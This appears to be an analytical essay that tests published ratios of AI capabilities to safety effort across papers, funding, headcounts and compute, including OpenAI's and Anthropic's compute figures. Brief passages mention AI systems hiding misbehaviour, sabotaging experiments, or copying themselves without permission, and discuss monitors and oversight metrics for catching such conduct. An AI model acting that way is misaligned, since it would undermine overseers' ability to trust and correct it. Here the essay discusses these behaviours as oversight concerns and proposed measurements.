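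A stricter test for safety would push the ratio back up. In the same paper, Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that research should count as reducing risk only if it improves safety more than general capabilities. They warn that companies may pass off ordinary progress as safety work. ETO doesn't apply this test, so some of the articles in its 2 percent would fail it. The fifty to one ratio from Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore combines a loose definition of capabilities with a looser definition of safety than they recommend, and it's hard to tell which affects the ratio more.

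### Newer counts

The claim still roughly holds for the AI literature as a whole. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, published in 2025, gives about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, again about 2 percent. The almanac's latest data, for 2019 to 2024, imply a share of nearly 3 percent. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says they are 21 percent of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. It also counts nearly 200,000 medical articles, roughly 10 percent of all AI articles, so that total is about 2 million. Some of the apparent rise from 2 to 3 percent may come from rounding or changes to the database.

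The share of safety papers has grown much faster at the leading conferences. It reached 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, according to the project that classified their papers. The 1 to 3 percent figure is therefore probably well out of date for cutting-edge published research.

The share can depend even more on which papers are counted in the total than on the year. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12.5 percent. Its sample covers only leading AI companies and a few American universities, including Stanford and Berkeley, from January 2020 to March 2025, and leaves out most of the applied work that fills the almanac.

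| Count | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Clusters that are mostly AI papers, as of 2021 | 0.8 percent |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2017 to 2022 | 2 percent |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018 to 2023 | About 2 percent |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019 to 2024 | Nearly 3 percent (calculated) |
| Classification by a language model | Papers at ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 8.3 percent |
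| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from selected companies and universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5 percent |

### What a count of papers leaves out

The 1 to 3 percent figure is the best documented of the well-known ratio claims. Readers can check the definition and how the counters applied it, and dispute their choices, which they can't do with Harris's 30 to 1. But the figure counts papers, and most people who quote it care about how much effort goes into safety.

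A paper can represent a week of work or several years of it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, counts as one paper, and so does a four-page workshop paper by two students, on safety or any other topic. In their notes, Bengio and colleagues cite a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the whole process of training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

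Safety's share of AI research is about twice as high when the same data is measured by citations instead of articles. In its 2024 summary, ETO reported that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety therefore had about 4 percent of the citations, with 2 percent of the articles. Citations measure attention rather than effort, so the higher figure isn't necessarily better.

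The counts also miss much of the work at the companies at the centre of the debate. ETO warns that companies may never write up some of their research. Coverage of their public work is uneven too. ETO's almanac page lists the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Google is first with 363, and the list includes Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and household appliances, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of research on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues had to add papers from those sites to the academic database they were using.

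Another review found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. That is about 32 a year, while ETO's broader count averages 7,500 safety articles a year for 2018 to 2023. Doubling the three companies' output would hardly have changed the worldwide share of safety papers.

Paper counts leave out both capabilities and safety work, so it's unclear which way the 1 to 3 percent figure is biased. Commercial secrecy makes capabilities research look smaller than it is, but safety researchers also put much of their work in blog posts and forum discussions that academic databases don't cover.

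The paper share can't support claims about budgets without further information. Semafor responded to ETO's finding in April 2024 by arguing that politicians who care about AI safety would probably achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. That may be good advice, but a shortage of papers doesn't establish a shortage of money. To get from one to the other, we need to know what a safety paper costs compared with other AI papers. If *p* is safety's share of papers and *c* is the average cost of a safety paper divided by the average cost of any other AI paper, then:

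safety's share of spending = *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 2 percent, safety gets 2 percent of the money only if *c* is 1. If a safety paper costs a fifth as much as the others, the share of spending falls to 0.4 percent, and if it costs twice as much, the share rises to 3.9 percent. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor ETO estimates *c*. It is probably below 1, since the most expensive work in AI is training very large models, but we can't tell from the papers how far below.

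## Sums of money: the 2,000-to-1 claim and others like it

Comparing sums of money directly avoids having to guess what a paper costs. But when Harris attributed the 2,000-to-1 ratio to Russell in two podcast interviews released in April 2026, he didn't say in either one which two amounts Russell had compared, or where Russell had made the comparison.

### Harris's two versions

The first interview, with Chris Williamson of the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, came out on 2 April. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Harris said there was "currently" a 2,000-to-1 gap between the money for making AI more powerful and the money for making it "controllable, aligned, or safe".

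Eight days later the podcast *Making Sense* released a conversation between Tristan Harris and its host, Sam Harris (no relation). In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris introduces the ratio as one that Russell often uses, then corrects himself and calls it "a stat from 2 years ago", which would date it to about spring 2024. Spending on AI has grown greatly since then, so the ratio would still hold only if safety funding had grown just as fast.

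He then said that AI safety research organisations were getting $133 million, less than the AI labs spend in a single day. He dated this figure to October or November 2025, "if I remember correctly", and again named no source. By his own account, this figure and the 2,000-to-1 ratio are more than a year apart, though a listener could easily take the $133 million for the safety side of that ratio.

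Sam Harris then recalled a headcount from *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Tristan Harris appears. Someone in the film had said that about 20,000 people were working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can) and about 200 on AI safety. Tristan Harris agreed. That is 100 to 1, so if both ratios were right at the same time, capabilities work would have 20 times as much money per person as safety work. Salaries alone are unlikely to explain that difference, so the 2,000-to-1 figure probably includes spending on chips and buildings.

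### Russell's side of it

It is hard to find a talk or paper in which Russell states the ratio, let alone shows a calculation. One may well exist, since Harris says Russell uses the figure often. Without it, readers can't tell which sums Russell compared, or whether he meant the ratio as a careful estimate or a rough indication of scale.

Russell gave a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, in July 2024, a few months after the date Harris's correction points to. In it, he put the cash value of artificial general intelligence at $15 quadrillion or more (Russell, 2024). People were then discussing a trillion-dollar investment in a coming generation of data centres, which he said "sounds like a lot of money, but it's not". He thought the incentive to pursue such a large sum would grow as it got closer, making the industry harder to stop or redirect.

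He also wanted a research institute of "truly global scale and funding levels", and companies that would build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to today's AI companies. So he clearly thinks this kind of work gets far too little money. But he gave no ratio in the talk, and no estimate of what safety work receives.

Part of the talk makes the ratio harder to define. Russell called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it treats AI systems as if they had arrived on an alien spaceship and somebody else had to make them harmless. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, as engineers try to do with aircraft and nuclear power stations. At a company that worked this way, the same people would make the system both useful and safe, so the company's whole budget could count as either capabilities or safety spending.

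### Older comparisons

People were comparing sums of money long before Harris's interviews. In the online discussion *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, a commenter said in February 2017 that AI research received "something like 100 times" as much funding as AI safety research. The commenter thought it would be weird for a project to spend only 1 percent of its effort on making sure it was doing what it should.

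That is reasonable to say about a single project, but the 100 to 1 ratio describes a whole field, including small academic projects that posed no danger. The same comment points out that civil engineers don't have a separate name for building bridges that stay up. If AI researchers worked like that, most safety spending would be counted in ordinary project budgets, and the ratio of AI funding to "AI safety" funding would look even worse.

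80,000 Hours estimated in its 2022 profile of AI risk that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, while spending billions on advancing AI. "Billions" is too vague to give a single ratio. At $2 billion the ratio would be 40 to 1, and at $10 billion it would be 200 to 1. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 would require $100 billion of spending on advancing AI, which is more than "billions" would normally suggest.

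The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure the technologies it develops don't destroy it. In a note, he put the ice cream market at about $60 billion in 2018 and spending aimed at reducing existential risk at around $100 million, which works out at 600 to 1.

Ord's ratio measures something different from Harris's. It compares spending on ice cream with spending to reduce the risks from AI, engineered diseases and other dangers, so it can't show how AI money is divided. It does show that the world could afford to spend much more on these risks, and ice cream is a useful comparison because nobody thinks the world needs $60 billion of it. The claim would hold even if Ord had underestimated safety spending by a factor of 100.

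### What goes on each side

Safety spending can mean at least three things. The narrowest definition covers only grants from philanthropists. A wider one covers the budgets of safety organisations outside AI companies, which may also get money from governments or contracts. The widest adds spending on safety teams inside AI companies, including the computing power they use.

Harris's $133 million seems to be the second kind, since he describes it as money for safety research organisations. McAleese's 2025 headcount allows a rough check. His total is 1,100 people, or 1,015 without the 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and $133 million divided among those 1,015 is about $130,000 each. That is a believable average for a mix of university groups and small charities in several countries, though it looks low for organisations that pay American technical salaries,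 rent offices and buy computing power. The sum is probably the right order of magnitude for outside organisations, but it may leave some of them out.

If the 85 researchers on the company teams cost $1 million a year each (an invented but not outlandish figure), they would add $85 million and bring the total to $218 million. The computing power they use could add much more, but the companies don't publish what it costs.

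The capabilities figure varies even more. The closest match to safety research would be capabilities research and development, meaning salaries and research compute. Few people quote that sum, because companies rarely separate it from the rest of their spending.

Total investment is easier to find, but it covers companies that only sell AI products, and it can include the same money several times. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI developer. The developer pays it to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends it on a data centre. Anyone who adds up investment, developers' spending and construction will get $30 billion.

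Data-center construction is also a flawed measure of spending on capabilities work. Much of the computing power will serve customers, and some will run software that has little to do with AI. A data center also lasts for years, while a charity typically spends a grant on salaries soon after getting it. If a $30 billion data center is useful for five years, it costs an average of $6 billion a year, but a count of construction spending includes the full $30 billion in the years when the builders are paid. Safety researchers at AI companies also run their experiments on the same chips, so a ratio that counts the entire building as capabilities spending counts their experiments as capabilities work.

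### One safety sum and three totals

Keeping the safety side at $133 million shows how much the choice of total matters.

Harris supplied the first total. If the labs spend more than $133 million a day, they spend more than $48.5 billion a year, and the ratio is more than 365 to 1. He didn't say which labs he meant.

The second is capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which goes mostly to construction and equipment. Tom's Hardware (2026), using a count by the *Financial Times*, put it at about $410 billion for 2025. That makes the ratio about 3,100 to 1. The total includes things like Amazon's warehouses but leaves out every other company that builds data centres.

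Fortune (2026) gives a vaguer total. Its article on the AI race, which discusses Russell's warnings, says countries and corporations are spending "hundreds of billions of dollars". That means at least $200 billion, or a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. The article came out in February 2026 and uses the present tense, so its total may not match calendar year 2025 exactly.

| Total compared with $133 million for safety | Sum | Ratio |
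|---|---|---|
| AI labs' spending, from Harris's single-day comparison | More than $48.5 billion | More than 365 to 1 |
| Spending by countries and corporations, lowest reading of Fortune | $200 billion | About 1,500 to 1 |
| Capital spending by four large technology companies, from Tom's Hardware | About $410 billion | About 3,100 to 1 |

The highest ratio is more than eight times the lowest, even though they all use the same safety figure. A ratio of exactly 2,000 to 1 would require a capabilities figure of $266 billion, which is well within this range. Harris's figure is therefore believable for 2025 if it compares outside safety organisations with everything the industry spends, including buildings. This doesn't confirm a figure from 2024 or show what Russell counted.

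The ratio is also very sensitive to the safety figure. Adding $1 billion to it, less than half a percent of the $266 billion, would bring 2,000 to 1 down to about 235 to 1. That billion could be computing power that company safety teams already use, or the budget of one company of the sort Russell wants. Anyone who quotes 2,000 to 1 for the whole of AI safety, as Harris did, is therefore assuming that company safety work costs very little. That may be true, but Harris offered no evidence for it.

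### How figures degrade

As people copy and update these ratios, they can stop matching the sums behind them. For example, a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference website, gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1 next to the sums it is supposed to describe, which are over $100 billion for capabilities and $250 million to $400 million for safety. Dividing $100 billion by the safety figures gives a ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1.

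The word "over" can't account for the 10,000-to-1 figure, which would require capabilities spending of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion at that level of safety spending. The ratio would also be right if capabilities spending were $100 billion and safety spending were $10 million. Perhaps somebody calculated the ratio from an older and much smaller safety sum, and a later editor updated the sum without recalculating the ratio. Or the ratio and the sums may have come from different sources.

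Another page on the same site gives a ratio between 100 to 1 and 150 to 1. The figures on the two pages differ by a factor of up to 100.

Neither page is good evidence about spending, but the first shows its arithmetic, so readers can find the mistake. They can't check Harris's 2,000-to-1 ratio that way. If Russell's original comparison used a narrow definition of safety spending or a forecast of investment, Harris's version omits that detail, and the ratio sounds just as precise without it.

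### Data centres against research grants

A critic could fairly question the value of dividing the cost of data centres by the budgets of research charities, because the money buys different things. Data centre spending goes mostly on concrete, power equipment and chips, while research charities spend mostly on salaries. Safety researchers also couldn't sensibly spend $266 billion next year.

The best defence of the ratio is that both sums reflect choices about where money goes. The people who built the data centres could have built fewer and paid for more work on controlling the systems that run there. On this view, the two sums can be compared even though they serve different purposes, because the ratio is meant to show how money is divided between those purposes. Harris makes roughly this argument in the *Making Sense* interview. He lists harms such as deepfakes and says that governing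 AI and strengthening society against it is "what we should be redirecting all of this investment into".

But it isn't obvious how much of the money anyone could redirect. In the same interview, Harris argues that AI companies have raised and borrowed so much that subscriptions and advertising can't pay it back. He thinks only replacing human labour, a market he puts at $50 trillion, would be enough. If he is right, investors put the money in because they expect an enormous return, and many would take it elsewhere if the plan were to spend it on safety research that earns nothing.

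Governments could still change how the money is divided without persuading investors. In his 2024 talk, Russell proposed that developers should have to prove their systems won't cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Companies would pay for those proofs from their own budgets, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. This would greatly increase safety spending, but a ratio based on grants or outside organisations would not include any of it.

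That makes the ratio of industry spending to outside safety budgets a poor measure of how carefully companies build their systems, though it is more useful as a rough measure of how well equipped outsiders are to check the companies' work. If $133 million is about right, independent organisations have less to spend in a year than the four technology companies spend on buildings and equipment every three hours.

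## What AI companies have pledged and disclosed

Outsiders have to guess how a frontier developer divides its resources, although the developer itself can check. McAleese estimated in 2025, from websites and similar evidence, that Anthropic had about 40 technical safety researchers. Websites are even less useful for estimating how much compute those researchers use, and a ratio like Harris's 2,000 to 1 depends heavily on that amount.

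Two AI companies have put a percentage on safety's share of compute. OpenAI made a promise in July 2023, and Anthropic published a measurement in September 2026. Each percentage means little unless the reader knows what total it refers to.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to find ways to align AI systems much smarter than people. With the announcement, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

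The words "to date" fix the pledged amount at a fifth of OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, rather than a fifth of its current compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and spending, says that OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12, Epoch calculates that capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025.

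Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and then grew at those rates:

| Date | Total compute | Pledged compute | Pledged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20 percent |
| July 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7 percent |
| July 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2 percent |
| July 2026 | 2,250 | 20 | 0.9 percent |
| July 2027 | 5,625 | 20 | 0.4 percent |

According to Epoch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A fifth of that is $10 billion, while 0.9 percent is about $450 million.

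The table also assumes that "over four years" means alignment researchers have all 20 units for the whole period, which is a generous reading. On a narrower reading, OpenAI promised only as much computing as 20 units can do in one year, spread over four years, or 5 units at a time. But if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the starting total was larger than what the company was running that summer, and the pledge was larger too.

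Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do, as Leike had said, and was committed to doing it. Neither man gave an amount of compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20 percent.

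The evidence that OpenAI fell short therefore comes from a former insider and unnamed sources, not from usage records. It is still fairly strong, because Leike ran the team and would have known if it was short of chips. But it covers only the first ten months of a four-year pledge that runs until July 2027. In the example above, OpenAI could by now supply the full 20 units with less than 1 percent of its capacity. So a company could leave its alignment researchers short at the start, when a fifth of its chips was a real sacrifice, and still keep to the wording by catching up once the same amount had become a small share of its capacity.

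### Anthropic's 6 percent

In April 2025, CBS News asked AI companies what share of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. Anthropic gave one about 17 months later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI R&D its own AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work.

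If all the other R&D compute counts as capabilities work, the ratio of capabilities to safety is 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1. That is less lopsided than any of the well-known ratios of people or money, but 6% is still far below the one-third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues want spent on safety.

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic counted as safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the compute went to "safety monitoring". That would normally mean watching what AI agents do and stopping them if they misbehave, rather than doing research. Anthropic does a lot of this monitoring, and Mint reports that the company's monitors analysed more than a billion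 agent decisions in August. Ghaffary's wording is probably imprecise, since Infobae's description is more specific and fits Mint's broader phrase "safety work". But if monitoring did make up much of the 6 percent, safety research got less than the figure suggests.

Even with an agreed list of topics, someone has to decide where each computing job belongs. Evaluations are hard to classify because testing whether a model can write malware uses much the same tools as testing whether it has become a better programmer. Training on human feedback is just as hard to classify because it makes a model both safer and more useful. Gan notes that the 6 percent relies on "best-effort labels". He also cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, in which the company says it plans and assesses its compute as a single pool, "on a total basis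 rather than by individual workload". A company that doesn't normally track compute by type of work will have had to reconstruct the breakdown in order to disclose it.

One week is also a short time to measure a research programme. If a developer uses 100 units of research compute, with 6 on safety and 40 on a single large training run, safety's share is 6 percent. When the run ends and those 40 units go to serving customers, the share rises to 10 percent, even though the safety work hasn't changed. A week of heavy testing before a release could also raise the share. The week in July may have been typical, but confirming that would require figures from several weeks.

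According to Gan's figures from the registration statement, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. If the amount of safety compute had stayed fixed, its share would have fallen to a quarter of what it was. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down.

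Mint also reports that safety's share of what it calls AI-driven AI R&D was about 12 percent, a ratio of about 7 to 1. One possible reason for the difference from the overall figure is that large training runs use many chips but little agent work, so they add to the overall total without adding much to the AI-driven part.

### From research compute to all compute

A frontier developer also runs models for its customers, which the 6 percent figure doesn't count. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62 percent and at least 73 percent, respectively, for everything else, which includes free users and the company's internal use of its own models as well as research.

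Gan also cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic put about 60 percent of its 2025 compute spending into R&D. This fits the registration statement, because free users and internal use could easily make up the rest of the 62 percent or more. Epoch published its estimate in February 2026, months before Anthropic filed, so outsiders can evidently estimate the R&D share roughly correctly.

If 60 percent of compute goes to R&D and 6 percent of that goes to safety, safety gets about 3.6 percent of all compute. This estimate is rough because it combines spending in 2025 with usage in one week of 2026. A company with these proportions would have to multiply its safety compute by 5.6 to reach a third of R&D compute, and by more than 9 to reach a third of all compute, so it matters which compute Hinton meant when he asked for about a third.

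For OpenAI, Gan cites Epoch estimates that about three quarters of compute spending went to R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates separate research from serving customers, but not safety research from capabilities research, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio between the latter two. Outsiders will probably always find the split between research and serving customers easier to see. Gan points to work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, while distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is harder. Training a model to be honest uses chips in much the same way as training it to write better code.

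Without records, people rank the developers largely by reputation. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a post on a personal website, gives the ranking that it says the AI safety community generally believes. Anthropic is first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines at about the same level, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The post, whose author thinks the safety share should be very high, tries to check this ranking against what the companies publish. That is a sensible use of public information, but like any paper count, it misses unpublished work.

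Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan observes that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research. A signatory can therefore comply whether it uses 1 percent or 30 percent of its research compute on safety.

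### Headcounts when AI agents do research

Counts of people also look dated because AI systems now do some of the work at Anthropic. The company's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes it as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code and testing it.

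By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude models led 26 percent of its AI R&D that month, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic said Claude was not yet working fully autonomously in any area it measured.

Comparing the 30,000 agents with McAleese's figure of 40 safety researchers isn't useful. Dividing one by the other gives 750 to 1, but some of the agents work on safety. An agent may also run for only a few minutes before another replaces it, so it is far from equivalent to a full-time worker.

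In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended safety research problem and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute, and recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. A headcount of safety researchers would include the two humans but none of the agents.

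The result comes from a single task with a clear score that the agents could work to improve. Much safety research has no such score, so the result can't show that $18,000 of compute generally beats two people. But it shows that the amount of safety research a company does can change substantially without anyone joining or leaving the safety team.

The same goes for capabilities research, where the effect on the ratio could be quite misleading. Suppose the imaginary company from earlier, with 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, lets 45 of the 90 go and gives their work to agents. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the company appears to have doubled its relative commitment to safety when it has only automated half of its capabilities team.

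One could try to correct a headcount for the help that each side gets:

effective ratio = ratio of people × (capabilities speed-up / safety speed-up)

If AI agents make capabilities researchers four times as productive and safety researchers twice as productive, a 9 to 1 ratio of people becomes an 18 to 1 ratio of output. If the speed-ups are reversed, the output ratio is 4.5 to 1. Nobody has published good figures for either speed-up, and an average would hide big differences between tasks.

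*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the worse case. Safety work may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. An agent can try thousands of ways to raise a benchmark score, but it is much less clear which measure it should raise to make a model trustworthy. The nine-agent experiment is only weak evidence against this, because its task came with a score.

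Compute ratios account for the work of AI agents better than headcounts do, because agents run on chips and their work is included in the compute total. The ratios still don't reflect differences in how much useful research capabilities and safety work each get from an hour on a chip.

### What companies could record

Chan and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their paper in March 2026, six months before Anthropic's post. They propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI R&D and what follows from it. Three of them cover the kinds of resources that ratio claims count:

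- the number and seniority of AI researchers at frontier companies, and how widely their performance varies
- the distribution of compute across different R&D activities
- compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI R&D

They regard all three as relatively straightforward for companies to track. The measures are mainly meant to reveal automation, not to show how many resources go to safety. A falling headcount, a rising compute share of R&D spending, or a shift of compute towards running models inside the company would each suggest that AI is replacing researchers. In the imaginary company, which spends $100 million on salaries and $900 million on research compute, the compute share is 90 percent.

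Chan and colleagues propose comparing safety with capabilities mainly by measuring progress. They want companies to test AI systems on safety and capabilities research tasks and see which kind improves faster. They also suggest surveying staff about how much AI helps them, and comparing the answers of safety teams with those of teams that do the initial training of large models. A more demanding option is to run trials comparing people working with AI, people alone, and AI alone. Any of these methods could give rough values for the speed-ups in the formula above, which counts of staff or chips cannot.

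Some of their other proposals concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the R&D process. Companies would log how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions such as whether to deploy a model, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. They would also count the times an AI system tried to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. A company could devote a respectable share of its compute to safety and still do badly on all of these measures.

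The compute metric needs a system for classifying compute use, which Chan and colleagues list as future work. Anthropic's best-effort labels are an early attempt at one. Governments would need a much more rigorous system if they wanted to require a minimum safety share. Gan reports that in August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. A rule like that would give companies a reason to label any arguable case as safety work, so an auditor would have to check what the work was for.

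Developers won't want to publish everything an auditor sees. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect data on compute distribution and the compute share of spending in confidence, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would be enough to test a claim like Harris's, but they wouldn't reveal which companies had a very low safety share.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first in-depth outside study of Anthropic's research speed, drew on internal data and staff interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic, although it cooperated with the study, redacted most of the evidence that METR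 had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have shown rivals how to achieve it themselves. That is a reasonable defence for keeping research methods secret, but it applies much less to safety's share of compute. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to train a better model from knowing that the share is 6 percent, and Anthropic has already published the figure for one week. Publishing it every quarter, with a description of what the labels cover, would reveal little more.

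## The 2023 call to spend at least a third of AI R&D on safety

In one sentence of a seven-page paper from 24 October 2023, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on "safety and ethical use". It is the only spending target they recommend, and they don't show how they arrived at it.

The paper came out a week before politicians, technology executives and academics met at Bletchley Park for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Insurance Journal (2023) counted three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate among the authors. The Turing winners were Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. All three and another signatory, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists described in Noema's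 *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The paper by Bengio and colleagues had 24 authors, none of whom gave a frontier developer as their affiliation in 2023, so the request came from people who would not have to provide the money. One of them, commenting below an online copy, was pleased that top academics from China and the West had written it "with no participation from industry". That slightly overstates their independence. According to the disclosures in the 2024 version, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023.

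The same commenter called the paper the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, "aside from pausing AI". Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The call to spend a third on safety is a milder request, because a company could meet it and keep training larger models. The authors also wanted governments to be ready to pause development if a system showed worrying capabilities, but as a separate measure.

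### The 2023 and 2024 versions

The *Science* version came out on 20 May 2024, just before a second AI summit opened in Seoul. Trevor Darrell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had joined, bringing the number of authors to 25. Bengio and colleagues kept the one-third figure but changed the surrounding text.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas listed | Five | Nine |
| Reducing bias | Not on the list | On the list |
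| Defences against AI-enabled attacks | Not on the list | On the list |
| Purpose of the money | Safety and ethical use | The listed research areas, and safety and ethical use |
| Suggested forms of government support | None | Research grants, prizes and advance market commitments |
| Citation to a 2021 paper on safety problems | On the sentence after the request | On the request itself |

The 2023 list covers oversight, robustness, interpretability, risk evaluations and problems that may emerge in future systems. The request also mentions "ethical use", but nothing on the list explains it. The 2024 version partly addresses this by adding methods to reduce bias and to integrate the values of the populations that AI will affect. It also splits evaluation into three areas: what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do harm, and how much risk it poses in use.

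The longer list makes the one-third target easier to reach. Suppose a social media company pays a research team to detect influence campaigns run with AI. That team has no obvious place on the 2023 list, but it fits the 2024 heading "Resilience", which covers tools against large-scale influence operations. Counting the team's work as safety would raise the company's safety share without any new spending.

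The unchanged fraction also suggests that the authors made a general judgement about how much would be enough, rather than adding up the cost of each research area. A total calculated from those costs should have changed when they nearly doubled the number of areas. This isn't conclusive, since they presented the 2023 list as a set of examples and "safety and ethical use" was always broad.

The new ideas for government support raise an accounting problem. One of them is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if somebody develops it. A funder could promise $100 million for a reliable test of whether a model is hiding its abilities, and pay nothing for ten years because nobody produces one. The paper doesn't specify whether such a promise would count towards the one-third in the year the funder makes it or the year it pays.

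### No derivation, and a citation that doesn't supply one

Both versions introduce the request with the words "Given the stakes". The *Science* version makes the fuller case for spending more. Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of these problems, so further research may well make progress. They also argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

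They also argue that until researchers know how to build reliably safe systems, a developer must either risk building an unsafe one or fall behind rivals who take that risk. If safety stays too difficult, governments would need extreme measures to stop companies from skimping on it. Funding safety research now could therefore prevent the need for much harsher regulation later.

These are good reasons to spend more than companies and governments do now, and perhaps a lot more, but none of them favours a third over a quarter or a half. To arrive at a fraction, the authors would have needed something like an estimate of what the research would cost, an estimate of how much risk each extra million dollars removes, or a figure from another dangerous industry. They discuss aviation, medicines and nuclear energy as models for regulation, but give no figures for what those industries spend on safety.

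"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also says its authors "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time". Someone could take that as a reason to spend more than a third, because the problem is so hard, or to put more of the effort into regulation.

Anyone who looks for a source for the fraction will find a citation at the end of the sentence in the *Science* version. It leads to Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, where "ML" stands for machine learning. Their paper is a research agenda with four parts:

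- robustness, which means withstanding attacks and unusual events
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and finding abilities that developers didn't expect
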